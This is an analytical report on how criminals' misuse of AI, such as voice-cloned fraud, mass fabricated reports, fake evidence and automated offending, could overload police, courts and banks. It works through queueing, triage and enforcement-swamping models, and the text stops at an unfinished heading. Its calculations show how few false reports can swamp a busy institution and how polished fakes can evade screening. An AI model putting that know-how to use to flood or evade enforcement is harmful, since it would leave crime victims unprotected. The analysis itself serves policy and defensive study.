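# How AI misuse could impair institutions' capacity to respond to antisocial actors

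## How institutions respond to wrongdoing

Police forces, courts, regulators, banks, online platforms and computer-security teams contain most wrongdoing. Their staff notice that something is wrong, work out who did it and step in before the damage spreads. People could weaken that protection by using artificial intelligence to commit more offences than the staff can handle, or to mislead the staff about what happened. Whether AI misuse slows responses in this way is a separate question from whether a slower response could let a containable harm grow into a large-scale disaster. A month's delay in tracing a deliberately released pathogen might lead to catastrophe, while the same delay in a fraud case is bad for the victim but has no obvious way of causing one.

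An antisocial actor is a person or group that knowingly harms others or breaks rules that protect them, such as a fraudster, an abuser, a saboteur or a terrorist. A responding institution is any public or private body whose work includes detecting, judging, stopping or repairing wrongdoing. Many institutions fit this description. For fraud alone, the UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) calls for collaboration between government, regulators, law enforcement, national security agencies, industry and nonprofit organisations.

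*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines AI misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. The paper acknowledges that the concept is "contentious and political", because people disagree about what counts as harm. One of its examples is a government using facial recognition to persecute a minority, which the officials responsible would presumably consider legitimate policing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds the condition that the user must be acting against the developer's intent. Under that definition, a fraudster who buys a voice cloner from someone who built it for fraud is not misusing it. The broader definition is better suited to questions about institutions, because the police have the same work to do whatever the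 developer intended.

### A voice-cloning fraud, step by step

The response chain is the series of steps from a harmful act to its containment: detection, reporting, triage, investigation, decision, action and repair. An everyday fraud involves all of them. Suppose a scammer clones the voice of a retired widow's grandson from a short clip found online, then phones her in Leeds. Posing as the grandson and sounding panicked, the caller says he has wrecked a car, is in jail and needs money. This is the usual story, according to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency. The widow transfers £4,000.

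Detection may take minutes or days, and some callers insist on secrecy to delay it. A bank clerk may find the payment odd and ask about it. ConsumerAffairs' *That panicked call from a loved one could be AI* (2026) treats bank employees as a line of defence because the victim still has to act, however good the fake voice is. If nobody asks, the widow learns the truth when she next speaks to her real grandson.

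She then has to report it. She can ring her bank, and she can contact Report Fraud, the national service that replaced Action Fraud in December 2025. *Report fraud*, an account of the change by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes an online form and a phone line, and mentions that a parliamentary committee had called the old service a "black hole" for victims' reports. That reputation probably discouraged reporting, and most victims do not report. The UK's statistics office estimated 4.5 million frauds in England and Wales in the year to June 2026 (ONS, 2026), while Report Fraud received 348,944 reports directly. The ratio of about one in thirteen is rough because the ONS survey and the reporting service cover somewhat different populations. Still, the police have no report to act on for a large share of frauds.

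Triage means deciding which incoming reports staff handle first, or at all. The widow's report goes through it more than once. The form has structured questions about the type of fraud, and central analysts then choose which lines of enquiry to pursue and pass them to local forces. Stop! Think Fraud's *What happens after you report fraud* explains that these forces make their own assessment. By mid-2026, reviewing a report, deciding whether to refer it and updating the victim took five days on average, according to City of London Police (2026), the lead force for fraud. The service also picks out serious and complex cases for specialist investigators. A single loss of £4,000 would probably not qualify unless an analyst linked it to others.

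Investigators must trace the money and try to establish who carried out the act, which is called attribution. The voice doesn't help identify the offender, since it is the grandson's. The evidence is spread across bank accounts, phone numbers and online services, and an investigator may have to wait for a different company to supply each record. Few officers do this work. RUSI, a British security think tank, put fraud's share of police resources at about 1% when it reviewed the government's 2023 strategy. No source gives a separate time for this step, but Northern Ireland publishes how long whole cases take. The Department of Justice (Northern Ireland)'s *Case Processing Time 2025-26* (2026) gives a median of 549 days for fraud, the slowest offence group, against 209 days for all cases. The count starts on the day the police receive a report of the offence or detect it themselves.

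Next, prosecutors decide whether to charge. In early 2026, the CPS, the prosecution service for England and Wales, took a median of two days and a mean of 43.1 days to authorise a charge, across all offences. Most decisions are quick, but a minority take months. A court then decides guilt. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the median Crown Court case took 181 days from charge to completion, and 435 days if the defendant pleaded not guilty and went before a jury.

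Someone at a bank could save the widow's money much earlier by stopping the payment or blocking the receiving account. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, urges firms and police to act on early signals, before the money has gone, in its *Fraud Report 2026 press release* (2026). Police can also have accounts frozen. In a month-long national operation in 2026, they made 557 arrests and secured £9 million through account freezing orders, according to Police Professional's *Response to fraud must transform faster, warns City of London Police* (2026). Repair comes afterwards and involves refunding or recovering the money and helping the victim avoid a second fraud.

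Response delay is the time between the start of a harm and the first action that effectively limits it. For the widow, it ends when a bank freezes her £4,000. If the money has already left the country, no later step will shorten the delay. For the people next on the caller's list, it ends when the police make an arrest or a phone company cuts the line. The wait for a verdict eighteen months later counts as response delay only if the fraudster was free to carry on until then. Court waiting times are easier to find than statistics on the first effective action, but using them as a substitute can overstate or understate the response delay.

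### Harm, capacity and delay

The number of harmful acts, the delay before a response and response capacity (the number of cases an institution can handle properly in a given time) can change independently, though people often confuse them. City of London Police received 193 reports in which victims named AI as a factor in 2024-25 and 956 in 2025-26, and the reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Yet between January and June 2026, the average time for review, referral decisions and victim updates fell from 37 days to five. The new reporting system probably explains much of the faster handling. These figures are a weak test of whether AI can strain the system, because 956 reports are well under 1% of what the service receives and many victims will not know that a voice was synthetic.

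Some simple arithmetic shows when extra harm turns into extra delay. Take an office that can handle 100 reports a week and receives 90. If AI-assisted fraud pushes arrivals to 98, more people suffer, but apart from some bunching in busy weeks nobody waits longer. If arrivals reach 105, the backlog grows by five a week and stands at 260 after a year. With staff taking reports in order, a new one waits for roughly

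delay ≈ backlog ÷ capacity = 260 ÷ 100 = 2.6 weeks.

The office is still working as fast as before. If arrivals then drop back to 100 a week, the 2.6-week wait remains even though the surge has ended, because nothing is reducing the backlog.

The Crown Court in England and Wales resembles this office. It completed a similar number of cases in 2024 and 2025, but received more than it completed. The Ministry of Justice reports that open cases rose from 74,106 to 80,203 over 2025, and their median age from 165 to 188 days. The ministry's *Access to justice* (2026) reports 114,490 disposals (completed cases) in 2025. At that rate, the backlog amounted to 7.8 months of work at the start of the year and 8.4 months at the end. The backlog has been growing since early 2023, and AI need not have contributed to that growth.

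Institutions can also lose capacity without losing staff, if each case takes more work. When a defendant pleads not guilty and a jury hears the case, a fraud trial takes 58.1 hours of hearings on average, more than three times the average of 17.0 hours for all offences. AI misuse that made evidence harder to check would reduce capacity by adding work to each case.

### Why most people must not offend

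No country has enough police and courts to deal with everyone who might break the law. Police and courts cope because most people do not offend, partly because of deterrence, the prevention of crime through the threat of punishment. Threats vary in certainty (how likely an offender is to face punishment), swiftness (how soon) and severity (how harsh it is). The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, ranks certainty far above severity and reports that swift and certain sanctions work better than harsh ones. Offenders know little about the sentences for particular crimes, and making long sentences longer deters very few of them.

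The chance of getting caught deters crime, but the National Institute of Justice found no evidence that a higher chance of conviction or imprisonment deters it further. If this also holds for online offences, AI misuse that hides offenders from detection threatens deterrence more than AI misuse that overloads the courts.

Tyler (2025) points out in *Perceptual Deterrence* that people act on the risk of being caught as they perceive it, which is often far from the actual risk. A real drop in detection might therefore not affect offenders' behaviour until they hear about it. A rumour that the police have given up on fraud could also encourage offenders even if detection has not changed.

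*Certainty as a Foundation for Justice*, from the US think tank the Niskanen Center, explains that when punishment is close to certain, the threat alone stops most would-be offenders, so institutions can spend scarce resources on the serious and persistent ones it does not stop. The estimated 4.5 million frauds a year are nearly three times the 1.6 million or so criminal cases of every kind that the Crown Court and magistrates' courts completed in 2025. One fraudster can commit hundreds of frauds, so the courts would not need a separate case for each. But they could not try everyone if even a small share of the honest population took up fraud. Theorists call this danger enforcement swamping, in which offences rise but enforcement capacity does not, so each offender's chance of punishment falls.

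### Lawful use of the same channels

AI can also strain institutions without anyone doing wrong. The widow's family might use a chatbot to write a twelve-page complaint to her bank, with case law attached. The complaint may well be justified, but it still takes longer to read than a one-page letter. Agentic flooding is a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a service, caused by AI use, that substantially strains the service. Adversarial flooding is agentic flooding done in bad faith, for gain or to disable the service. When many honest people each send a reasonable request and the total overwhelms an office, the harm is closer to what Shah and colleagues call a structural risk, which no change in a single person's behaviour could have prevented.

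Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. Anderljung and Hazell describe how a Harvard student in 2019 used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they had been written. The student deliberately deceived a public body but hardly seems like an antisocial actor. Partly in response to the incident, the US government added tests to its federal comment portal that are meant to keep out automated submissions. Such tests are a form of friction, which is any cost or effort that limits how many requests reach an institution, such as a fee or an identity check. Friction also affects honest users. This is an instance of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, Anderljung and Hazell's term for the way nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders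 good ones.

The person at the back of the queue waits just as long whether the requests in front came from fraudsters or from families using chatbots. An offender can benefit from the delay in either case, even without having used AI. The distinction matters for choosing remedies, because prosecution can deter fraudsters but does not reduce honest demand. It also matters for interpreting evidence. A rise in AI-written complaints shows that the load has grown, but it is weak evidence of misuse unless someone has checked who sent them and why.

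Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Conceptual arguments can show that a mechanism makes sense, and mathematical models can show what follows from stated assumptions, but only observation can show whether either describes the world. Experiments can isolate a cause, though usually in an artificial setting. Administrative records and security data capture real volumes and waiting times but seldom show why they changed. The Office for National Statistics warns, for instance, that a change in recorded fraud may reflect new recording methods as well as changes in fraud itself. Interviews and case histories can show how a delay arose in one place, but not how common such delays are. Disasters that have not happened can be studied only through scenarios and risk estimates, which depend heavily on the judgement of the people who make them.

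## Arguments that AI misuse could slow the response

For *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues drew on a 2017 Oxford workshop of specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. They expected AI to make attacks harder to trace and cheaper, so that more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. They warned that without a serious effort to identify and punish attackers, a constant run of low- to medium-level attacks could erode people's trust in each other and in government.

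Shah and colleagues argue that laws, police forces and intelligence services prevent most deliberate severe harm in two ways. They make it impossible, for example by intercepting an attack, or deter it with the threat of prison. AI could weaken both. It could give a lone user weapons expertise and the equivalent of a large workforce, so more people could cause severe harm. It could also weaken deterrence by helping offenders evade surveillance and avoid capture. Laws, norms and monitoring may lag behind because AI is developing quickly and defensive institutions take time to adapt. Shah and colleagues add that automation makes an offender less dependent on other people. That probably makes offenders harder to stop and detect, since accomplices can refuse to help or go to the police.

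Evasion delays the start of a response, and outdated procedures slow it down once it has started. More harm lengthens the delay only if the institution has little spare capacity. Shah and colleagues give each of these points a few sentences and don't estimate the size of any effect. They also accept that AI may help the police counter evasion, so AI's overall effect on detection is unclear. Other writers describe more specific mechanisms, which make it easier to see which steps of the response chain would slow down.

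### Cheap text fills intake channels

Many institutions have never needed to limit the number of reports or complaints they accept, because writing one has taken effort. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* gives the example of *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because AI had generated so many of them. According to the essay, newspapers, legislators and courts have the same problem. Police forces couldn't respond as the magazine did, because they have to keep taking reports of crime.

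*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) explains that people send a request if they expect the benefit to outweigh the trouble of sending it, so more requests become worthwhile when AI reduces that trouble. Individuals rarely calculate this carefully, but the rule often describes a whole population quite well. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, years before modern chatbots, reports rose by 33%. Many public services run close to capacity, so an increase of that size could easily create a queue at the reporting and triage steps.

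Honest users alone can cause all of this, but an antisocial actor could do it on purpose. Schmitz and colleagues mention attackers who want to incapacitate an agency, and "vexatious litigants", who file many meritless claims that they are legally entitled to file. The effort involved has so far kept such people rare. Suppose AI can generate a false report in one minute and a person needs 20 minutes to review it. In an eight-hour day, one computer could produce 480 reports, which would take one reviewer 160 hours, or four working weeks, to clear. Brundage and colleagues anticipated a related attack in which many automated users overwhelm a website while clicking and browsing like humans, which would make them hard to block without blocking real users.

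Schmitz and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that governments can probably stop most flooding. Fees, limits on requests per person and in-person requirements reduce demand quickly. Extra staff and redesigned services raise capacity, though more slowly. These options are good reason to doubt that flooding will disable a tax office for long. They suit crime reporting less well, because a fee would discourage the victims the police most need to hear from. A limit on the number of reports would also do little about their length or complexity.

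### Fabricated evidence and deniable evidence

Investigators and courts rely heavily on recordings, messages and documents. AI makes these easy to fake, but checking them is still slow, and it would be irresponsible to skip the check when a mistake could send an innocent person to prison. A convincing fake therefore uses up investigators' time even if they eventually reject it. The strain on investigators is greatest just after a violent incident. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports a warning from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, that people are increasingly using AI tools after events such as terror attacks to spread disinformation and incite violence. Police may then have to decide what to do about a video before anyone has verified it.

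Guilty people can also claim that genuine evidence is fake. The advantage they gain is called the liar's dividend, and they can get it without using AI themselves, as long as their audience knows that convincing fakes exist. An investigator may need days to authenticate a real recording that a politician dismissed in one sentence. Researchers have run experiments on whether such denials persuade people, but checking the evidence takes time even when the denials persuade no one.

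Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give two reasons to doubt automatic detectors as a remedy for AI misuse. First, offenders can train their systems to evade a detector. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found a version of this problem. When they used a detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless they also trained the detector on many of those articles. Second, a detector that works in principle may be impractical. Screening phone calls for cloned voices could mean monitoring ordinary people's calls, paying for a lot of computation and raising false alarms about real speakers.

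A stronger objection is that cases seldom depend on a single piece of evidence. Courts dealt with forged letters and lying witnesses long before AI, and investigators can compare a recording with phone records, payments and testimony. In the case of the widow in Leeds, they can trace the money without proving that the voice was synthetic. Fabrication and denial are likely to cause the longest delays when one recording is almost the only evidence, as in an allegation about a private conversation.

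### Hiding who acted

Investigators often identify offenders through the places they went or the people they spoke to. Brundage and colleagues argue that automating a task lets the person behind it stay anonymous. In one of their fictional scenarios, a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a finance minister at a ministry. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, but they cannot identify the buyer, who paid in cash, and shops around Berlin sell several hundred robots of that make every week. Brundage and colleagues also expect anonymity, and emotional distance from the victim, to make some people more willing to attack. If so, difficulty identifying offenders would increase the number of offences as well as lengthen investigations.

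The scenario is less persuasive than it looks because the cash purchase, rather than the automation, stops the investigators. Automation may even leave new traces, such as user accounts, payments for computing and an AI company's logs. Police can also use AI. Brundage and colleagues mention facial recognition and social network analysis, and they call states' growing ability to detect and stop crimes a key variable.

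Institutions can also respond quickly when attribution is slow. A bank can freeze an account, and a security team can disconnect an infected computer, without knowing who is responsible. Weak attribution mainly delays arrest, which matters most when the offender would otherwise commit more crimes.

### Machine speed and human procedure

An automated harm may be over before anyone has authorised a response. Take a fraudster who completes five frauds a day and whom the police stop after five days. The number of victims is

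harm before the response = rate of harm × response delay = 5 × 5 = 25.

If automation raises the rate from 5 frauds a day to 50, the same five-day delay allows 250 frauds. The police would have to act within half a day to keep the total at 25. In this example, AI increases the harm done during the delay without lengthening it.

Offenders may also take up a new technology years before institutions do. Security technologist Bruce Schneier's essay *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (Schneier on Security), adapted from his book *Liars and Outliers*, illustrates this with the early motorcar. A bank robber could just start using one to get away. The town's police department had to decide it needed a car, find the money, choose and buy a model, write policies, and train officers. If only one department did so, the robber could move to another town. Schneier thinks the same thing happened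 with internet crime, where the police took most of a decade to catch up. The amount that attackers can get away with, which he calls the "scope of defection", grows during the lag. In remarks reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Hat 2012* (2012), he called the lag a "security gap" and said that the police's lack of cyber training made it worse.

Schneier's own exceptions weaken any general rule that new technology favours criminals at first. Fingerprinting helped the police immediately and gave criminals nothing comparable, while radios helped both sides but the police more. Schneier (2013), in *Our Security Models Will Never Work*, also accepts that society has usually won even when the police lagged behind, because offenders could not do enough damage to destroy it. He doubts this will last because he expects individuals to eventually gain access to tools as destructive as a printed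 virus. His pessimism therefore depends on attacks becoming more destructive, and would apply even if the police were no slower than before.

Institutions can partly close the speed gap by automating their own work. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure quickly, and a bank's software can block a payment in seconds. The gap is harder to close where the law requires human judgement. Warrants and appeals are slow partly because they protect innocent people, and few citizens would want courts to automate convictions.

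### Distrust, intimidation and deadlock

Some responses, such as quarantine during an epidemic, work only if many people agree to take part. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) use the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. They ran workshops on hypothetical crises to explore how threats to these processes could affect timely decisions and collective action.

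International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* describes how this could happen. People who receive conflicting information reach conflicting conclusions, so they struggle to coordinate. Distrust of experts then closes channels officials might have used to settle the disagreement. Unreliable information can also hide an emerging threat, which would delay both its detection and decisions about it. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, argues that hyperrealistic fakes and rising distrust of government and the news media are making epistemic security harder to defend. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security*, crises accelerate and become harder to manage when information systems fail. An antisocial actor could exploit this by manufacturing disagreement, for example by inventing hundreds of residents who oppose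 an evacuation.

The argument that intimidation causes delay is much weaker. The British think tank Demos (2025) recommends better protection for election candidates against online threats. Witnesses, prosecutors or regulators might plausibly drop a case after receiving a stream of personalised threats, but this goes well beyond the Demos proposal.

Most responding institutions can act without public agreement. Police, for example, can apply to freeze an account without persuading residents first. People also disagreed during crises long before generative AI, sometimes with good reason, so it is hard to tell how much delay AI adds. Workshops can show that participants find a scenario plausible, but not how often it would happen. Manufactured distrust seems to be a serious concern in epidemics, bank runs and riots, but a minor one in ordinary fraud.

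### The institution as a target

Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, offers a single framework for these kinds of harm. Agency here means the ability to choose one's own goals and make effective plans to achieve them. Swarup starts from a model in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires from which it selects a goal, and intentions, which are full or partial plans for reaching that goal. Swarup then imagines an adversary who wants to reduce the agent's agency and lists six ways to do it. The table applies them to a hypothetical police fraud unit.

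| Swarup's attack on agency | Possible example for a fraud unit |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent's actions from succeeding | Software moves stolen money before the unit can freeze it |
| Disrupt its planning | Someone tampers with the AI tool that ranks cases |
| Steer its desires and goals | Fake complaints persuade the unit to concentrate on a minor offence |
| Make it believe that its desires are unachievable | False stories convince officers that online fraud is unsolvable |
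| Damage its ability to form true beliefs | Fabricated evidence points to the wrong suspect |
| Leave it with only bad options | A flood of reports forces it to choose between a long queue and a closed phone line |

Swarup argues that most of these attacks used to require far more power than the target had, which made them impractical on a large scale. Generative AI changes this by making customised messages cheap to produce in bulk. Swarup also thinks an agent must be able to tell when it is under attack, since otherwise it will keep making new plans as each one fails. For example, a fraud unit that mistook false reports for real ones might hire more staff every year and never catch up.

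The analogy is limited because an institution contains people with different beliefs and aims, and Swarup accepts that existing theories of agency cannot yet handle overlapping groups and organisations in general. The framework also doesn't measure delay. If fake complaints steered the fraud unit towards a minor offence, it might close those cases quickly and report short average times while serious frauds waited.

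### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Police, banks and courts can use AI too, so the case for slower responses depends partly on which side benefits more. Scholars of international relations call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, propose measuring it as

R = D ÷ A,

where D is the defender's investment and A is the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. A higher R means an easier attack. If the defender spends £1 million and the attacker needs £500,000, R is 2. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to £100,000 and nothing else changes, R rises to 10.

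Garfinkel and Dafoe mainly ask what happens when both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, which rises as both sides' tools improve. On average, the attacker finds 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defender misses, and can exploit them. That gives 9 exploitable flaws when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and none when p is 1, because the defender has then found everything.

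This result depends on the number of flaws being finite. There is no limit to the number of false reports someone can write, so a reporting service can never finish dealing with them. It could keep up only if the effort needed to check a report fell about as fast as the effort needed to write one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, warn that forecasts of the balance have a poor record. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened the defence. Cybersecurity specialists disagree about AI in much the same way:

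- CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must protect everything, though AI has traditionally helped defenders to scale up their work.
- *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain, because AI is good at recognising patterns and struggles with creative deception. Claims about what AI is bad at have tended to date quickly, and this argument relies on one.
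- *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field.

Shevlane and Dafoe are more pessimistic about misuse that exploits people's habits. They ask whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, and argue that the answer depends on how hard a vulnerability is to fix. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, but a social vulnerability may be a useful habit that nobody wants to give up. In one case they cite, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, exploiting people's habit of identifying each other by voice. The problem resembles a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete fix was to replace the lock systems building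 by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion is tentative, and they expect some solution to exist in many cases. An institution can sometimes compensate for a social vulnerability without changing anyone's habits. For example, a bank that holds unusual payments for a day protects customers who still trust a familiar voice, but it also delays honest customers' urgent payments.

### Malice, advanced AI and shared tools

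The five mechanisms differ in how much they depend on bad intent. Honest people can flood a service, and distrust can grow without anyone organising it. Slow adoption of technology would exist even without criminals, although offenders exploit it. Fabricating evidence, denying genuine evidence and hiding responsibility for a crime nearly always involve intent to deceive.

Most of the mechanisms do not need advanced AI. GPT-2 was enough to generate the fake comments in Idaho, and criminals were cloning voices by 2019. More capable systems matter most for speed and for hiding who acted, and these two mechanisms could become considerably stronger as AI improves. An agent that can carry out a whole fraud or intrusion removes the human pauses between steps and reduces the need for accomplices.

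Institutions can offset some of these effects by using AI themselves. This is most likely to work for fast technical actions, such as blocking payments and patching software. When institutions are flooded with submissions, the gain may not last. Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* mentions that Brazil's courts began using AI to triage cases and then faced a growing number of cases filed with AI help. If AI lets triage staff process ten times as many reports but the number of investigators stays the same, the backlog also just moves to the investigation step. People who fabricate evidence repeatedly try to evade detectors, and it is uncertain whether AI does more to help investigators identify attackers or to help attackers hide. AI seems least useful against distrust, since an automated statement is unlikely to reassure people who already doubt the police.

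Brundage and colleagues expect governments and large companies to get defensive tools early, while small firms, poorly funded states and individuals wait for cheap products or regulation. They infer that the largest harms, such as an attack on a weapons facility, are also the least likely, though this depends on how fast attacks and defences develop. If they are right, AI misuse could slow the response to everyday crime for years while making catastrophic attacks on the best-defended targets only slightly easier.

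## Models of enforcement with too little capacity

Simple mathematical models show how, when an institution is near the limit of its capacity, a small rise in cases can cause a large rise in waiting times, and a brief disruption can cause a lasting rise in crime. Unless the text names a source, the numbers below are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic. None is an estimate for a real police force or court.

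### A queue close to its limit

An office that can handle 100 cases a day and receives 95 seems to have room to spare. But cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a queue forms on busy days. With only five spare places a day, staff then need a long time to clear it. In the simplest queueing model, which has a single line, random arrivals and random handling times, the mean time a case spends in the office is

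T = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

| Arrivals a day (capacity 100) | Mean time in the office |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days |
| 99 | 1 day |
| 120 | No stable mean; the backlog grows by 20 a day |

Between the first two rows, 15 extra cases a day raise arrivals by 19% and quadruple the mean time. In an office that received 20 cases a day, the same 15 extra cases would raise the mean time only from 0.0125 to about 0.015 days. Someone who wants to slow an institution down therefore needs far fewer false reports if the institution is already busy. Once arrivals exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies, and the backlog grows for as long as the surge lasts.

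*Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) applies the same formula to academic journals that receive a surge of easily produced AI-written papers, and assumes the journals' capacity stays fixed. Bichler and Gopal mention that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by about 42% after the release of ChatGPT. The same increase would take the office in the table from 80 cases a day to about 114, well past its limit.

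The length of the queue also depends on how much cases differ from each other. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work with a more general formula for the wait before anyone starts on a case:

wait = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × mean handling time.

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c² measures how widely handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). With 80 arrivals a day, ρ is 0.8 and the mean handling time is 0.01 days. If c² is 1, the wait is 4 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.04 days, and adding the handling time gives the 0.05 days in the table. If c² rises to 5 because a few cases are enormous, the wait triples to 0.12 days, even though the number of cases and the total work stay the same. In practice, a vexatious litigant's enormous filings would also add to the total work, so the wait would grow further.

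A single queue is a crude model of a police force because staff deal with emergencies first. Priority rules can keep urgent cases moving and shift the delay to other cases, but only if staff can tell which cases are urgent.

### Fabricated reports at triage

Suppose an institution receives 10,000 reports, of which 200 are serious. A screening tool correctly flags 90% of the serious ones, or 180, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490. That makes 670 flagged reports. Staff have time for 500 investigations and cannot tell the flagged reports apart, so they choose among them at random. The number of serious cases they reach is

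180 × (500 ÷ 670) ≈ 134.

Now someone submits 40,000 fabricated reports, and the tool flags 5% of those too. The pile of flagged reports grows by 2,000, to 2,670, and the number of serious cases reached falls to

180 × (500 ÷ 2,670) ≈ 34.

The tool is as accurate as before and the staff complete just as many investigations, but 100 serious cases that would have been investigated no longer are. A manager who counted only completed investigations would not notice the change. To investigate 134 serious cases again, the institution would need room for almost 2,000 investigations, four times its capacity.

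The assumption that only 5% of fake reports fool the tool is optimistic. A person who fabricates reports would presumably try to make them look serious, and 2,000 fakes that all fooled the tool would do as much damage as 40,000 at the 5% rate. Bichler and Gopal reach a related result for journals whose reviewers adjust their standards to what they receive. If reviewers reward polished writing and the worthless papers are more polished than the genuine ones, this adjustment lets more worthless papers through. Crime reporting could have the same weakness, since a frightened victim typing in a hurry may well write less fluently than a chatbot.

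In other respects the calculation is too pessimistic. It assumes that a fake report takes as long to investigate as a real one, but the institution's loss depends heavily on how easily staff can recognise fakes. If investigators could dismiss each fake in a fifth of the usual time, they would reach about 84 serious cases instead of 34. Fakes from one source may also share an account or wording, which would let staff discard thousands at once.

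If the 40,000 extra reports came from honest people with minor complaints, even a perfect detector of fabrications would not help. The institution would need a better way of judging how serious each report is. Bichler and Gopal make a similar point about journals, where a check for errors can catch flawed papers but not papers that are valid and unimportant.

Victims may also lose faith in a reporting service and stop using it. Bichler and Gopal model a similar effect in journals, where worthless papers make a journal's endorsement less credible, so fewer genuine authors submit. The worthless share then rises further, and beyond a certain point participation collapses. In the triage example, a serious report's chance of being investigated falls from 67% to 17%. If half the victims of serious crimes stopped reporting as a result, investigators would reach only about 17 cases.

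### How offending swamps enforcement

Both of these models assume that the number of real offences stays the same however badly the institution performs. Models of enforcement swamping drop that assumption. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report for the US National Institute of Justice, Kleiman (2005) argues that offenders find safety in numbers, as prey animals do. In *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) analyse how a swamped system can tip from a high rate of violations to a low one.

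Suppose 100 people each have the chance to commit one offence. The offence is worth 1 to the offender, the penalty is 4, and the institution can punish 20 people. If n people offend and the institution chooses among them at random, each one's chance of punishment is

p = 20 ÷ n, or 1 if n is 20 or less.

Offending pays if the gain is larger than the expected penalty, that is, if 1 > 4 × p.

When five people offend, the institution punishes all of them. Each gains 1 and loses 4, so they have reason to stop and nobody else has reason to start. When all 100 offend, the institution can punish only 20, so the expected penalty is 0.8. That is less than the gain, so nobody has reason to stop. Nobody offending and everyone offending are both equilibria, meaning that no one could do better by changing their behavior alone. The tipping point is 80 offenders, where the expected penalty equals the gain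 (4 × 20 ÷ 80 = 1). Below 80, people stop offending, which raises the risk for those who continue, while above 80 more people join in.

The same staff, applying the same penalty to the same population, could therefore face either no offences or 100, so a low crime rate does not show that an institution could cope with a high one.

Kleiman's example is a car park. Each day 1,000 commuters choose between paying $10 to park legally and risking a $30 fine, and one attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the expected fine is $3, so breaking the rule is cheaper. With four attendants, the expected fine rises to $12, and commuters start to switch. Once 200 have switched, the other 800 face an expected fine of $15. Eventually almost everyone parks legally, and three of the attendants can move to another car park. The extra enforcement therefore reduces punishment, with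 total fines falling from $3,000 a day to almost nothing.

In the example with 100 people, the bad equilibrium exists only if the institution can punish fewer than 25.

| Capacity | Expected penalty if all 100 offend | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1.04 | None; offending never pays |
| 20 | 0.80 | 80 offenders |
| 13 | 0.52 | 52 offenders |

An institution with a capacity of 26 is safe in this model, because offenders lose money even when everybody offends. If AI misuse doubled the work each case takes, for instance by making evidence harder to check, effective capacity would fall to 13 and the equilibrium in which everybody offends would return.

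Its return would not immediately cause crime. With a capacity of 13, the institution can still punish a lone offender with certainty. Something would have to push the number of offenders past 52, such as a rumour that the police had given up or an organised campaign. Kleiman concedes that 1,000 commuters who agreed to park illegally on the same day could overwhelm the one remaining attendant, but thinks offenders rarely coordinate so openly. The rarity of such coordination is less reassuring if one person can direct many automated offences, because nobody else has to agree to take part.

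Kleiman and Kilmer's theory also implies that brief changes in capacity can have lasting effects. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kleiman explains that a temporary increase in capacity can reduce violations permanently if it moves the system to the good equilibrium. A temporary loss should likewise be able to increase violations permanently. Suppose an institution with a capacity of 20 and no offenders loses half its capacity for a month to a flood of false reports. The tipping point falls to 40. If 50 people offend during that month, they gain from it, and the others gradually join them. When the flood ends and capacity returns to 20, all 100 people are offending and still gain from it. If capacity recovered to 26 instead, they would no longer gain, and the system would return to the good equilibrium. Spare capacity might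 therefore be worth keeping even if it looks wasteful in a quiet year.

### Concentrating punishment on announced targets

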